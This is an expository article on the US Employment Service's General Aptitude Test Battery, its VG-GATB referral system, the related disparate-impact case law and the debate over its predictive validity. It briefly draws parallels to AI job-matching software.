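# Aptitude testing in the US Employment Service and its lessons for AI job matching

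## The public employment service and its aptitude test

The US Employment Service is a free public job-placement network that the federal government and the states run jointly. For much of its history, job seekers registered at a local office, employers sent in their vacancies, and interviewers at the office usually chose which job seekers to refer to each employer, who still decided whom to hire. In the 1980s many offices began choosing by score on a single test, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), and ranked people by their percentile within their own racial or ethnic group. A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the scheme in the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) and endorsed adjusting the scores. Congress outlawed the practice in 1991.

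### The service and its users

Public job offices are older than the federal service. *The Public Employment Service*, the committee's history published by National Academies Press, places the first effective one in New York City in 1834, while *The Wagner-Peyser Act and U.S. Employment Service* (O'Leary and Eberts, 2008) starts with five Ohio cities in 1890. A federal service was created in 1918 to recruit for the war industries, but it nearly disappeared soon afterwards when its funding ran out. The lasting federal service dates from June 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt signed the Wagner-Peyser Act, which offered federal money to state employment services that accepted federal supervision. Private vacancies were scarce in the Depression, so at first the offices mostly placed people in public works. In 1935 the Social Security Act linked the service to unemployment insurance, and people had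 to register for work to draw benefits.

In program year 1987, about 19.2 million people applied to the service. Its offices referred about 6.9 million of them to employers and placed 3.2 million in jobs, or one applicant in six. But 7.0 million of the applicants were claiming unemployment insurance, and some of those may have registered only because the rules required it. The service spent about $750 million that year, or $234 for each person placed. The committee printed $205, which does not match its own totals.

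The service mattered most at the lower end of the labor market. In a 1988 survey that the committee cited, 68 percent of employers used it to find production or service workers and 23 percent to find managers. In 1975 about a third of job seekers had checked with their state's service, and twice as many had applied directly to employers. Between about 1980 and the end of the decade, the service shrank from about 2,400 local offices and a staff of 30,000 to 1,800 offices and fewer than 17,000 federally funded staff. By then the states were looking hard for cheaper ways to run it.

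### Referral by interviewer

A new applicant filled in a form and then talked to an interviewer, who noted schooling, experience and preferences and assigned one or more codes from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the Labor Department's catalogue of jobs. Vacancies got codes from the same book. The interviewer looked for a match and also judged who would suit the employer. The search could in principle include everyone on file, but most vacancies went to people who happened to be in the office, according to *The VG-GATB Program*, published by the National Academies Press.

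The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress (now the Government Accountability Office), examined the fairness of job referrals at ten local offices in five states. Its 1980 report, *Employment Service Needs To Emphasize Equal Opportunity In Job Referrals*, found little wrong with the number of referrals that minorities and women received. Nationally, minorities made up 30 percent of applicants in 1978 and received 31 percent of referrals. Women made up 45 percent of applicants and received 43 percent of referrals.

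But the service tended to refer minority applicants and women to lower-paying jobs. The auditors used placements as a stand-in for referrals, because the service did not normally record referrals by wage. Three-quarters of minority placements were in jobs paying under $3.50 an hour, against 67 percent of white placements. Women's wages averaged $3.22 an hour, 21 cents less than men's. At one office that did have wage data for referrals, minority applicants received 84 percent of the referrals to jobs paying less than $2.10 an hour and 42 percent of those to jobs paying more than $4.99. Women received 78 percent of the referrals in the lower wage group and 14 percent in the higher one.

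Much of this resulted from procedures that treated everyone alike. Some receptionists asked applicants what work they wanted before anyone had discussed what they were qualified for. Interviewers assigned codes based largely on past jobs, so people who had done low-paid work got referrals to more of it. Federal funding depended on the number of placements, which made interviewers hurry; one state limited interviews to 15 minutes.

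One Employment Service receptionist sent men with no work experience to the nonmanufacturing desk and women with none to the service desk. At another office, auditors found 58 vacancies, all paying $4 an hour or more, for which staff had referred only whites. For ten of them, staff passed over minority applicants registered under the right job code and referred whites registered under other codes. For one of the ten, a store manager's job, the interviewer referred a white schoolteacher with no managerial experience instead of two qualified minority applicants, and the staff could not recall why.

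The audit does not show how much of the wage gap the interviewers caused. GAO thought the larger causes were employers' low-paid listings and applicants' lack of skills, which the service did not control. Its wage averages also do not compare equally qualified people. Still, any estimate of how a test changed referrals has to use the referrals these offices actually made as its baseline, rather than those of a hypothetical neutral office.

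### A test built for research and counseling

Well before it had the GATB, the service was developing new tests for each occupation it studied, and it ended up with about a hundred. The Manpower Administration's *Manual for the USES General Aptitude Test Battery. Section III* (1970) describes two problems with this approach. Each study tried out a different selection of about 15 tests, so researchers could miss an ability that mattered in a job because they hadn't tested for it. They also couldn't easily group jobs into families by the abilities required, because workers in different jobs had not taken the same tests.

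The researchers solved this problem with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying abilities behind the results of many tests. They kept 15 tests, which measured ten abilities in about two and a half hours. This first GATB became the standard battery for the service's research in 1945, and state offices began using it in 1947. A later edition had 12 tests and measured nine aptitudes. *Farm Hand, Dairy (agric.) 1 411.884* (1968), a Labor Department study of dairy workers, lists the nine. They cover general learning, skill with words, numbers and spatial relations, the perception of shapes and of clerical detail, motor coordination, and the dexterity of the fingers and of the hands. Most of the tests use pencil and paper, but the dexterity tests use apparatus such as a pegboard.

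For more than thirty years the GATB was a minor part of the service's work. Counselors gave it to people who could not settle on an occupation and compared their scores with the aptitude patterns of different job families. Some employers also asked for tested applicants, and the service had norms for particular occupations to meet these requests. In the traditional office that the committee profiled, only a small percentage of applicants took the test. The VG-GATB system, introduced in the 1980s, was based on a new claim that GATB scores could guide referral to almost any job, including jobs in which nobody had studied the test. VG stands for validity generalization, which means inferring from pooled studies of some jobs that the test is valid for the rest.

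### What a score can and cannot tell an employer

GATB aptitude scores average 100 in the general working population, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 80 and 120. A percentile is the percentage of a comparison group that a person outscores, so a score of 120 is at about the 84th percentile of the working population. Percentiles depend on the comparison group. A score of 100 is at the 50th percentile of the working population, but at about the 69th percentile of a group that averages 90 with the same standard deviation.

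A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It is 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Among 121 knitting-mill workers, machine operators and hand decorators, the GATB's scores for eye-hand coordination and motor speed had a correlation of 0.81, which helped persuade the researchers to combine the two aptitudes.

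Now suppose that supervisors rate their workers out of ten, and that the ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The rating is the criterion, the measure of success that the test is supposed to predict. The correlation between test scores and the criterion is the test's validity. If the validity is 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, workers who score one standard deviation above average on the test will average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean rating, or 6.45 instead of 6. That difference is meaningful across thousands of hires but slight between two people. If ratings also follow a bell curve, a worker who scored 120 will get a better rating than one who scored 100 only about 59% of the time.

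A test's usefulness also depends on the selection ratio, the share of applicants the employer hires. Hiring 10 of 50 applicants gives a ratio of 0.2. An employer who hires 45 of the 50 gains little from any test, because nearly everyone gets a job whatever their score.

Adverse impact is a markedly lower selection rate for one group than for another. Federal guidelines of 1978 set a rule of thumb that a group's rate was suspect if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 30 percent of white applicants and 21 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

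Employers using the GATB could easily break the rule. The committee's report, from National Academies Press, found that Black and Hispanic test takers scored on average between half a standard deviation and a whole one below the majority group. At the smaller gap, with averages of 100 and 90 and a standard deviation of 20 in both groups, a cutoff score of 100 lets through 50 percent of the majority and 31 percent of the other group, a ratio of 0.62. Raising the cutoff to 120 lowers the rates to 16 and 7 percent and the ratio to about 0.42, even though the test and the gap in averages are unchanged.

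### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies, including the public employment service, from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but harms one group much more than others, without adequate justification. The Supreme Court's 1971 opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power* describes both at a single power station in North Carolina.

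Until 1965 Duke Power employed Black workers at the plant only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the departments reserved for whites. This policy was disparate treatment, and the company ended it in 1965. But on July 2 of that year, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to have a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. Soon afterward, existing employees without a diploma could qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so they would have excluded about half of all graduates. In an earlier case, the agency that enforces Title VII had found that 58 percent of whites and 6 percent of Black people passed a battery that included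 the same two tests, a Black-to-white ratio of about 0.10.

The lower courts found no intention to discriminate in these requirements, and the Supreme Court did not disagree. It ruled against the company anyway, because Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. If a test disproportionately excludes one group, the employer has to show that it relates to the job. Duke Power had not meaningfully studied whether its requirements did, and white employees who had never met them were doing the work satisfactorily and being promoted. The Court still allowed testing, but held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". That standard fit awkwardly with a battery of general aptitudes, and it made validity a legal question as well as a statistical one.

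The Employment Service began to revalidate its tests after *Griggs*. In the meantime, from the fall of 1972, it told state offices using the tests that they must refer minority applicants at no less than their share of applicants, provided that enough qualified people were available. *Pegues v. Mississippi State Employment Service* (Politz, 1983), an appeals court ruling on the office in Cleveland, Mississippi, describes this policy. In that ruling, the court treated an interviewer and a test differently.

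Because interviewers used discretion, the court looked for intent in their decisions. It found a pattern of intentional discrimination in 1969 and 1970, when the office sent women only to assembly jobs at a large local factory and men to better-paid jobs handling materials, though neither job required special skills. It rejected wage comparisons for later years because they did not account for applicants' qualifications. The court judged the tests by their effects, and the plaintiffs lost that claim. On a test for practical nurses, 13 of 29 Black applicants failed and none of 37 white applicants did. The pass rate for Black applicants was 55% of the rate for white applicants, far below four-fifths, but the court thought the sample too small and too poorly defined to support a conclusion. Five years later, in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims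 against discretionary decisions too.

### Software in the interviewer's place

An AI matching system is software that learns from data to rank jobs for people, or people for jobs. Examples include the recommender on a job site and a program that sorts résumés before a recruiter reads them. Like the interviewer with a card file, it affects which applicants an employer considers. The National Research Council asked how well the GATB predicted success at work, whether science could justify adjusting minority scores, and whether wider use of the test would make the economy much more productive. Which of these questions apply to software that learns its own way of ranking people, and what evidence is there on each?

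## How test scores decided who was referred

The Employment Service began trying out the VG-GATB system in a few states in 1981. The agency already had about 450 short versions of the GATB for particular occupations, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999), which reprints a policy notice from 1991. Each version used two to four of the nine aptitudes and set a minimum score on each, meant to screen out applicants who resembled the bottom third of the workers studied. Applicants either passed or failed these versions, while the new system ranked them. Its designers held that five rankings would cover all of the roughly 12,000 occupations in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*.

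### Why the planners put employers first

In 1986 staff of the federal service described the ideal office in *Conceptual Model of Full Service Validity Generalization Local Offices*, which the committee summarized in its report for National Academies Press. The staff counted the employer, the job seeker and the economy as a whole as clients. They believed they could design the service around only one, and they chose the employer.

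The service could offer job seekers only the vacancies that employers chose to list. In the 1960s, federal policy had shifted the offices' focus to people who had trouble finding work. Placements fell, and according to the committee's history from National Academies Press, many people in the service thought this was because employers had lost confidence in it. The planners expected that if offices referred more capable people, employers would send more and better vacancies. Job seekers would also gain, but only if they ranked high enough to get a call.

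The scheme also offered a way to save labor during deep staff cuts. The remaining offices didn't have time to interview every applicant separately, but one employee could register or test a whole group. The committee criticized how the service promoted the system, but credited the staff with trying to keep the offices working with far fewer people.

### From the front door to the test room

Suppose a woman comes to one of these offices looking for clerical work. Under the 1986 model, the receptionist sends her to a group session of about an hour, whereas in a traditional office she would wait for an interviewer. At the session, an employee describes the service, explains how to fill in the application form, and tries to persuade the group to take the GATB, since the office will use it to fill most of its vacancies. Anxious applicants can get a brochure called "Doing Your Best on Aptitude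 Tests."

She makes an appointment and returns another day for the test. The planners urged staff to administer it carefully, because the scores could help or hurt an applicant's chances for several years. The office then scores her test and enters the results in its computer file.

Some applicants would leave the standard process. The planners wanted offices to send people who could not read or did not speak English to community organizations, and people whose disabilities would interfere with the test to a counselor. Applicants with very low scores would also see a counselor, who might suggest remedial classes, vocational training or subsidized work. They could return to the standard process later if they became more competitive. The committee summarized the plan as one in which the Job Service, as many states called the Employment Service, would be "reserved largely for the able-bodied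 and the competitive."

### From twelve tests to five scores

Some of the GATB's twelve tests count toward more than one aptitude. The vocabulary test, for example, supplies the whole verbal score and also counts toward general learning ability, along with the tests of arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space.

For the VG-GATB system, the service grouped the nine aptitudes into three composites, each named after the letters of its parts:

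- GVN, the cognitive composite, combines general learning ability (G), verbal aptitude (V) and numerical aptitude (N).
- SPQ, the perceptual composite, combines spatial aptitude (S), form perception (P) and clerical perception (Q).
- KFM, the psychomotor composite, combines motor coordination (K), finger dexterity (F) and manual dexterity (M).

The service then had to decide how much each composite should count in each kind of job. *A Concurrent Validation Study of The United States Employment Service's Validity Generalization* (Hoover, 1987), a dissertation on bank clerks, explains how it did this. The service's researchers sorted the jobs in 515 earlier GATB studies by complexity. They then used regression, which finds the weights that make several scores together best predict an outcome. Cognitive ability counted most in complex jobs, and psychomotor ability counted more as jobs became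 simpler.

The perceptual composite added little to the predictions, because people who scored high on it also tended to score high on the other two. In four of the five job groups its weight was negative, so a higher perceptual score would have lowered an applicant's predicted performance. The researchers dropped it from those four formulas with almost no loss of accuracy.

The table gives the final weights. The last column shows the scores of an invented applicant with composites of 330 (cognitive), 315 (perceptual) and 285 (psychomotor). Each composite here is the sum of three aptitude scores, so someone average in every aptitude would score 300 on each.

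| Job family | Kind of work | Cognitive | Perceptual | Psychomotor | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Setting up machines, precision work | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 321 |
| II | Feeding machines and unloading them | 0.13 | – | 0.87 | 291 |
| III | Synthesizing information | 1.00 | – | – | 330 |
| IV | Analyzing, compiling, computing | 0.73 | – | 0.27 | 318 |
| V | Copying, comparing | 0.44 | – | 0.56 | 305 |

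A job's code in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* determined its family. The fourth digit rates how complex the work with data is, and the sixth rates how complex the work with things is. Lower digits mean more complex work. Jobs rated 0 for things went into Family I and jobs rated 6 into Family II. All other jobs were sorted by their data rating, with 0 or 1 going into Family III, 2 to 4 into Family IV, and 5 or 6 into Family V. A bank teller's code is 211.362-018, which has a 2 for things and a 3 for data, so the job belongs in Family IV.

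Families IV and V mattered most because they covered much of the clerical and production work that employers usually brought to the service. Family IV included bookkeepers and tellers, and Family V included sewing machine operators. By the counts in the National Academies' *GATB Validities*, about five in six of the workers in the GATB's validity studies held jobs in these two families, though the two families' share of the service's vacancies may have been different.

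Such large families put different jobs under one formula. Hoover studied tellers, bookkeepers and proof-machine operators at a bank, all in Family IV. The proof-machine operators spent 80 to 90 percent of their time keying in figures from checks and never met a customer, while the tellers served customers and handled cash. The American Bankers Association, which had its own test battery for entry-level bank jobs, put these three jobs into two families. Under the VG-GATB system, an applicant had the same score for all three jobs. In the National Academies' *Central Recommendations*, the committee later recommended calculating percentiles for smaller groups of more similar jobs within Families IV and V.

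Finally, the office converted each of the five scores to a percentile within the applicant's own racial or ethnic group. An employer saw only the percentile for the job family that included the vacancy.

### Searching the file

When an employer phoned in a vacancy for a bookkeeper, an employee gave the order an occupational code and a job family, and the computer looked for the applicants with the highest percentiles in that family, Family IV. The office called the highest scorer first and worked down the list, a method known as top-down search. Offices were also supposed to fill their best vacancies first, so that the best jobs would go to the people with the highest scores.

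Employers could narrow the search by requiring a certain amount of experience, a level of education or training, or a minimum test score. If an order required two years of experience, the office ranked only the applicants who had it. The occupational codes were broad, so the planners also wanted software that matched keywords. Without it, an employer who needed someone with word processing skills would get everyone with a clerical code.

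Federal law gave veterans priority in referral, so offices could not refer applicants by score alone. Offices usually ran a separate search for veterans. The committee preferred raising veterans' scores by about 5 or 10 percentile points, depending on disability. That would have kept veterans and other applicants in a single ranking and limited how far the preference could move anyone.

The file also included people who had not taken the GATB, but the office always searched the tested applicants first. A bookkeeper with ten years of experience and no test score would therefore come after every tested applicant who met the employer's requirements. The planners told offices to warn applicants about this rule, which gave applicants a strong reason to take a nominally voluntary test.

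The office then calls the people at the top of the list. If the woman from the group session is among them and wants the job, she comes in to arrange an interview with the employer and collect a referral card. This is her third trip to the office, and she has not yet met the employer. The old method of referring whoever was in the office was often faster, and it was better for an employer who needed someone by the next morning. Under the new method, employers who could wait had a choice from the whole file, and job seekers could be considered for vacancies that arrived when they were at home.

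Matching software today often follows the same steps of searching stored profiles, filtering them by keyword or experience, and returning a ranked list. The VG-GATB system ranked people with five published formulas, whereas an AI matching system learns its formulas from data.

### Offices in practice

By 1989 about 40 states had introduced the system in at least one office, but most of those offices added it to their existing procedures instead of replacing them. The committee named Virginia, Utah and Oklahoma as states with fully developed systems. At the other extreme, seven pilot offices in North Carolina had hoped to test 80 percent of applicants but tested 18 percent in 1982.

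The committee profiled one office that had reorganized all its work around the GATB. The office served a small town with a good deal of manufacturing, gave the test twice a day, four days a week, and tested about 75 percent of applicants. The rest could still get the ordinary services, but testing left the staff little time to serve them.

A rural office tried the full system and asked to drop it. Most of its work was for a single factory with high turnover, which needed new entry-level workers almost constantly. The office manager thought the test added little there and took too much staff time. The office still used its computer to match applicants to vacancies by other criteria, so an office could automate its search without ranking anyone by test score.

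In its 1991 notice, the U.S. Department of Labor said that about 30 states used the system and that no office used it for most of its referrals. This is hard to reconcile with the small-town office, unless many of the people tested there got referrals in other ways or the office had cut back by then. Either way, few job seekers in the 1980s can have depended on their GATB rank as completely as the model required.

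### What the ranking added

The committee had no doubt that computer files were far more efficient than searching cards by hand, but it was much less sure that top-down selection improved the group of people referred to an employer.

One reason was the amount of error in the ranking. At a validity of 0.3, an applicant who scores at the 69th percentile will do better on the job than one at the 50th only about 54 percent of the time, yet an office using top-down search always calls the higher scorer first.

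The other reason was that the employer's requirements had often already ruled out most applicants. Suppose an employer wants ten names from a file of 300 tested applicants, of whom only 12 have the bookkeeping experience it demands. The experience requirement removes 288 people, and the test removes two. The committee expected the gain from ranking to be especially small in jobs like this, which call for specialized training or experience.

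At the other end of the market, the committee noted, employers hiring unskilled labor would usually consider everyone who applied, so testing was an unnecessary burden. For the jobs in between, many applicants met the basic requirements and employers could be selective, so the score could decide who got an interview. The case for using it depended on how well it predicted how applicants would do the work.

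## How well the test predicted job performance

The Employment Service usually put the GATB's validity at 0.5 or higher in its technical reports. The committee examined the same studies and some newer ones, and estimated it at about 0.3. The difference affects how often ranking people by score puts the better worker first. In the earlier comparison of workers who scored 120 and 100, the higher scorer did better 59 percent of the time at a validity of 0.3. That would rise to 66 percent at 0.5 and fall to 56 percent at 0.2.

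The higher estimate came from John Hunter, a psychologist at Michigan State University who analyzed the studies for the service. Hunter combined hundreds of studies of particular jobs into estimates for whole job families, then raised the estimates to make up for two weaknesses in the data. The committee agreed with combining the studies but thought Hunter had raised the estimates too far.

### From many small studies to one estimate

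For more than fifty years, most personnel psychologists believed that how well a test predicted job performance depended on details of each workplace that nobody could identify in advance. Scores on a clerical test might have a correlation of 0.4 with supervisors' ratings at one company and almost none at another. Psychologists took such differences to be real, so they thought every employer needed its own study.

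Hunter and a colleague, Frank Schmidt, argued that most of these differences were sampling error, the chance variation that comes from studying a small group of workers. If a test's true validity is r and a study has N workers, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that sampling error adds to the results is about

(1 − r²)² / (N − 1)

With a true validity of 0.21 and 100 workers in each study, the standard deviation of the results from sampling error alone is about 0.10. So about a third of such studies would report a validity below 0.11 or above 0.31 even if the test worked equally well everywhere. *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993), which Hunter co-wrote, cites two studies that checked this directly. In those studies, results from repeated samples in a single setting varied about as much as results from different settings.

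The GATB data fit this account. Across all 755 studies in the committee's chapter for the National Academies, the cognitive composite's correlations ranged from below −0.2 to above 0.7, and only about half fell between 0.11 and 0.30. Among the 33 studies with more than 300 workers, 85 percent fell in that range.

Validity generalization pools the studies and averages their correlations, giving more weight to larger samples. The analyst then subtracts from the variance of those correlations the amount that sampling error would produce. In the newer studies of Family IV jobs, such as bookkeeper and teller, the cognitive composite had a mean correlation of 0.21 with job performance and a standard deviation of 0.11, or a variance of 0.0121. Sampling error accounts for roughly 0.0085 of that. The remaining 0.0036 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.06, the estimated spread of true validities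 from job to job.

The mean and the spread determine a 90 percent credibility value, the level that the true validity should exceed in nine jobs out of ten. On a bell curve, this value is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, which here is 0.21 − 1.28 × 0.06, or about 0.13. (The committee printed 0.12, presumably from unrounded figures.) Because the value is above zero, an office could expect the test to have at least some validity for nearly every job in the family, including jobs that nobody had studied. The committee accepted this reasoning only for jobs that resembled the ones in the studies, and it could not say how many of the remaining jobs did.

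Schmidt, Hunter and their colleagues refined the method and raised the share of variation they could attribute to sampling error and other flaws in the studies from 70 to 82 percent. They listed six more flaws they could not correct for and concluded that the true variation might be close to zero. But their claim was about the same kind of job in different workplaces. The committee still found real variation between jobs and told the service to keep running new validity studies.

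### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Eighty-three percent of the GATB studies compared test scores with job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors will not rate the same worker identically, and the random part of their ratings lowers the correlation with any test, however well the test predicts the work. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that is not random. Analysts estimate the correlation with error-free ratings by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability.

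Hunter assumed that supervisors' ratings had a reliability of 0.60. He divided each correlation by the square root of that figure, 0.775, which raised it by 29 percent. The committee assumed a reliability of 0.80, which raised correlations by 12 percent. A low assumed reliability favors the test because it attributes more of the weakness in a correlation to errors in the ratings.

Neither Hunter nor the committee had good data on the reliability of supervisors' ratings. Only 285 of the 755 studies measured it. In most of those, the same supervisor rated the same workers twice, about two weeks apart, and the average reliability was 0.86. But supervisors may remember their first ratings and repeat them. Comparing ratings from two supervisors is a better measure, but the committee found only four studies that did this. Hunter took a figure of 0.60 from the general literature on performance ratings.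 The committee reported that many psychologists thought this was too low, and it chose 0.80 as the cautious figure.

Better evidence came thirty years later, when Salgado and Moscoso (2019) went back to the service's original technical reports for *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* and found 39 studies that compared different raters. The average reliability was 0.70, halfway between the two assumptions. More than fifty of the validity figures used the combined ratings of two or more people, which are more reliable than one person's. Salgado and Moscoso calculate a reliability of 0.82 for two raters, so the committee's assumption was about right for those studies.

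The correction removes only random error. If supervisors consistently give higher ratings for something unrelated to the work, that preference still affects the corrected figure. Morris (2022) explains in *Meta-Analysis in Organizational Research* that the method treats any systematic bias in a measure as part of the true score.

### Correcting for range restriction

Suppose 100 people take a test and the employer hires the 25 with the highest scores. A year later the employer compares those 25 people's scores with their ratings. All of them scored well, so the scores differ little, and the correlation is weaker than it would have been among all 100. This is range restriction. The usual correction depends on U, the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the workers in the study:

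corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

When r is small, the corrected correlation is close to U times r. If the workers' standard deviation is 80 percent of the applicants', U is 1.25 and the correction raises the correlation by about 25 percent.

The GATB studies recorded the spread of workers' scores but not of applicants' scores, so Hunter pooled the workers from all the jobs and treated them as the applicant pool for each one. The committee objected that highly educated people tend not to apply for minimum-wage jobs, and that few recent high school graduates apply to be middle managers. If real applicants for a job are more alike than the whole workforce, Hunter's method makes U too large. Morris gives the example of a knowledge test for programmers. People who know nothing about programming seldom apply, and since the employer won't have to choose among them, their absence from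 the study is not a bias that needs correcting.

The committee could estimate range restriction only roughly. The cognitive composite had a standard deviation of 42.2 in the average study and 53.0 across all jobs, a ratio of 0.80. When the comparison was limited to workers in the same job family, the ratio rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, so even this crude narrowing of the pool removed a good part of the correction. The committee had no doubt that some range restriction existed, but it made no correction because it lacked data on real applicants. That choice favors a low estimate, just as Hunter's favors a high one.

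Hunter's assumption was also less strange for the Employment Service than for an ordinary employer. When an office searched its whole file to fill an entry-level vacancy, it ranked people who had never applied for that job and might not have thought of it. The file still covered a narrower range of people than the workforce did, because few managers or professionals used the service, and employers' requirements narrowed the range further. But for jobs with few requirements, the right correction was probably smaller than Hunter's and larger than zero.

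The committee calculated that Hunter's two corrections together raised correlations with job performance by 61 percent (1.29 × 1.25), while its own raised them by 12 percent. A 61 percent increase turns an observed 0.25 into 0.40, but Hunter's published overall figure for the cognitive composite was 0.47. Part of the difference may be due to his using a larger range correction than the committee thought. Salgado and Moscoso give his average range-restriction ratio for studies of job performance as 0.67, not 0.80. With that ratio, 0.25 becomes about 0.45, the average they say he reported for job performance. The overall figure also included studies of success in training, where correlations were higher.

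### The fall in the newer studies

Corrections explain only part of the difference between the two estimates. Hunter had 515 studies from 1945 to 1980, 80 percent of them from the 1950s and 1960s. The service later gave the committee another 264 studies from the 1970s and 1980s. The newer studies averaged 146 workers each, compared with about 75 in the older ones, so the two sets covered almost the same number of people. Even before any correction, the newer studies had lower correlations on all three composites.

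| | 515 older studies | 264 newer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38,620 | 38,521 |
| Cognitive composite | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Perceptual composite | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Psychomotor composite | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The committee could not explain why validity was lower in the newer studies. The criterion had not changed, since 83 percent of the studies in each set used performance on the job. The newer set contained more Family IV jobs, but validity had also fallen within families. In Family I, which covers machine setup and precision work, the cognitive composite's correlation with job performance dropped from 0.31 to 0.15. Range restriction could not explain the drop either, because it was slightly weaker in the newer studies, which should have raised their correlations.

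Some critics wanted to set the newer studies aside. The service had carried out many of them to collect data on minority workers, and the critics said it had rushed the work and combined workers from many employers to get enough people. If employers judged average work differently, combining their ratings would add noise. The committee had raw data from 174 studies, so it recalculated the validities separately for every employer with at least ten workers, and the averages hardly changed. The larger number of minority workers in the newer studies could explain little of the fall in validity, since the gap in validity between Black and white workers was much smaller.

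The committee called the drop in validity a mystery. Jobs might have come to need less manual skill, which would make the psychomotor scores predict less but would not explain the drop in the other two composites. The committee also noted that the military's aptitude battery had shown no similar decline. In the older studies, psychomotor and perceptual validities in Families IV and V were already drifting down over the decades, while cognitive validity held steady. The service had written reports for the older studies but none for the newer ones, so nobody could check how it had chosen the workers or collected the ratings.

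The lower correlations in the newer studies also cast doubt on the formulas the offices used. The weights came from the older studies, and in Family V they favored the psychomotor composite over the cognitive one. In the newer studies of that family, the psychomotor composite's correlation with performance was 0.16, down from 0.27 in the older ones, and the cognitive composite's was 0.18. The committee calculated that giving the cognitive composite twice the weight of the psychomotor one would be close to the best formula for both Family IV and Family V. This change would barely have affected average accuracy because the composites overlap so much, but it would have moved individual applicants up or down the list.

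### The committee's estimate

The committee estimated the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings at about 0.22 in the newer studies, or 0.25 after correcting for unreliable ratings. The corrected figure for the older studies was 0.35. Across all the studies, the committee estimated an average of about 0.30, with roughly 90 percent of the jobs studied between 0.20 and 0.40.

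The 0.35 is higher than the cognitive composite alone would give, since 0.25 raised by 12 percent is only 0.28. The committee did not explain how it reached 0.35. It may have been judging the best weighted score for each job family, which predicts better than any single composite.

One study also tested a VG-GATB score directly. Hoover compared the Family IV percentiles of the 219 bank clerks described earlier with their supervisors' ratings. The correlation was 0.16, or 0.18 after correction for unreliable ratings. The Employment Service's estimate for the same score was 0.53. Removing a 61 percent upward correction gives an observed correlation of about 0.33, and sampling error in a group of 219 would usually keep the result between about 0.21 and 0.45. The bank's result is therefore hard to reconcile with the service's estimate, though it is consistent with the committee's figure of 0.24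 for Family IV. However, the study covered only one employer, and the clerks there may have been unusually alike.

### The dispute since 1989

Hunter's figure remained in use after the committee's report. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of research on hiring methods, which became a standard reference, gave the validity of cognitive ability tests as 0.51. The number came from the older GATB studies of medium-complexity jobs. The observed correlation was 0.28, which the reliability correction raised to 0.36 and the range correction to 0.51. In 2008 Schmidt and other colleagues applied a newer range correction to Hunter's data and got higher values of 0.68 for the most complex jobs, 0.62 for medium ones and 0.50 for the simplest.

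Salgado and Moscoso tried to replace the assumptions with measurements of reliability and range restriction from 467 of the service's reports, which covered 630 samples of workers. Like Hunter, they used the whole workforce as the comparison group, but they found less restriction, with an average ratio of 0.77 for the cognitive composite in studies of job performance. They combined supervisors' ratings, production records and work samples, and estimated the validity for job performance at 0.50 in jobs of high complexity, 0.44 in medium and 0.32 in low. They concluded that Hunter's estimates were about 10 percent too high.

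Their results also depended on how performance was measured. In medium-complexity jobs, the validity was 0.55 when workers performed a sample of the work under test conditions, 0.44 for supervisors' ratings and 0.37 for production records. The test was better at predicting what people could do when observed than how much they ordinarily produced. All these figures come from a sample only about 6,000 people larger than Hunter's, so it probably leaves out most of the workers in the 264 newer studies, where the correlations were lowest.

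In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues made a much larger downward revision in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They argued that range corrections had inflated validities across the field, including in their own earlier work. About 80 percent of Hunter's GATB studies had tested people who already held the job. Their employers had hired them in some other way, perhaps by interview, so any restriction on test scores was indirect. Indirect restriction can call for a much smaller correction. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.60 of its original size, which calls for a correction of 67 percent. If the employer instead hires the top 30 percent on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 0.90, and the correction is about 11 percent.

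On this reasoning, Hunter's ratio of 0.67 was possible only if nearly every employer had already screened applicants with a test almost identical to the GATB and hired very few of them. Sackett and colleagues found that implausible, and pointed out that the 264 newer studies had a ratio of 0.94. They corrected the GATB figures only for unreliable ratings, using Hunter's reliability figure of 0.60, and got validities of 0.32 for the older studies and 0.27 for the newer ones. Combined with European and British data, these gave an overall validity of 0.31 for cognitive ability tests. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, replaced cognitive ability tests at the top of the ranking. Sackett called the paper a "course correction" in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the field's main professional society.

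Critics replied that the GATB reports give the actual spread of scores in each sample, and that measured restriction should count for more than an argument about how much to expect. Employers also narrow the range after hiring, when they dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones. Another objection was that studies of applicants and studies of current workers produce similar validities, which would be odd if only the applicant studies had serious restriction. The committee had found no consistent difference between the two designs in the GATB data. But according to Sackett and colleagues, employers never saw the scores in either kind of GATB study, in which case both explanations predict similar results and the finding does little to decide between them. The committee could not tell whether employers had used the scores.

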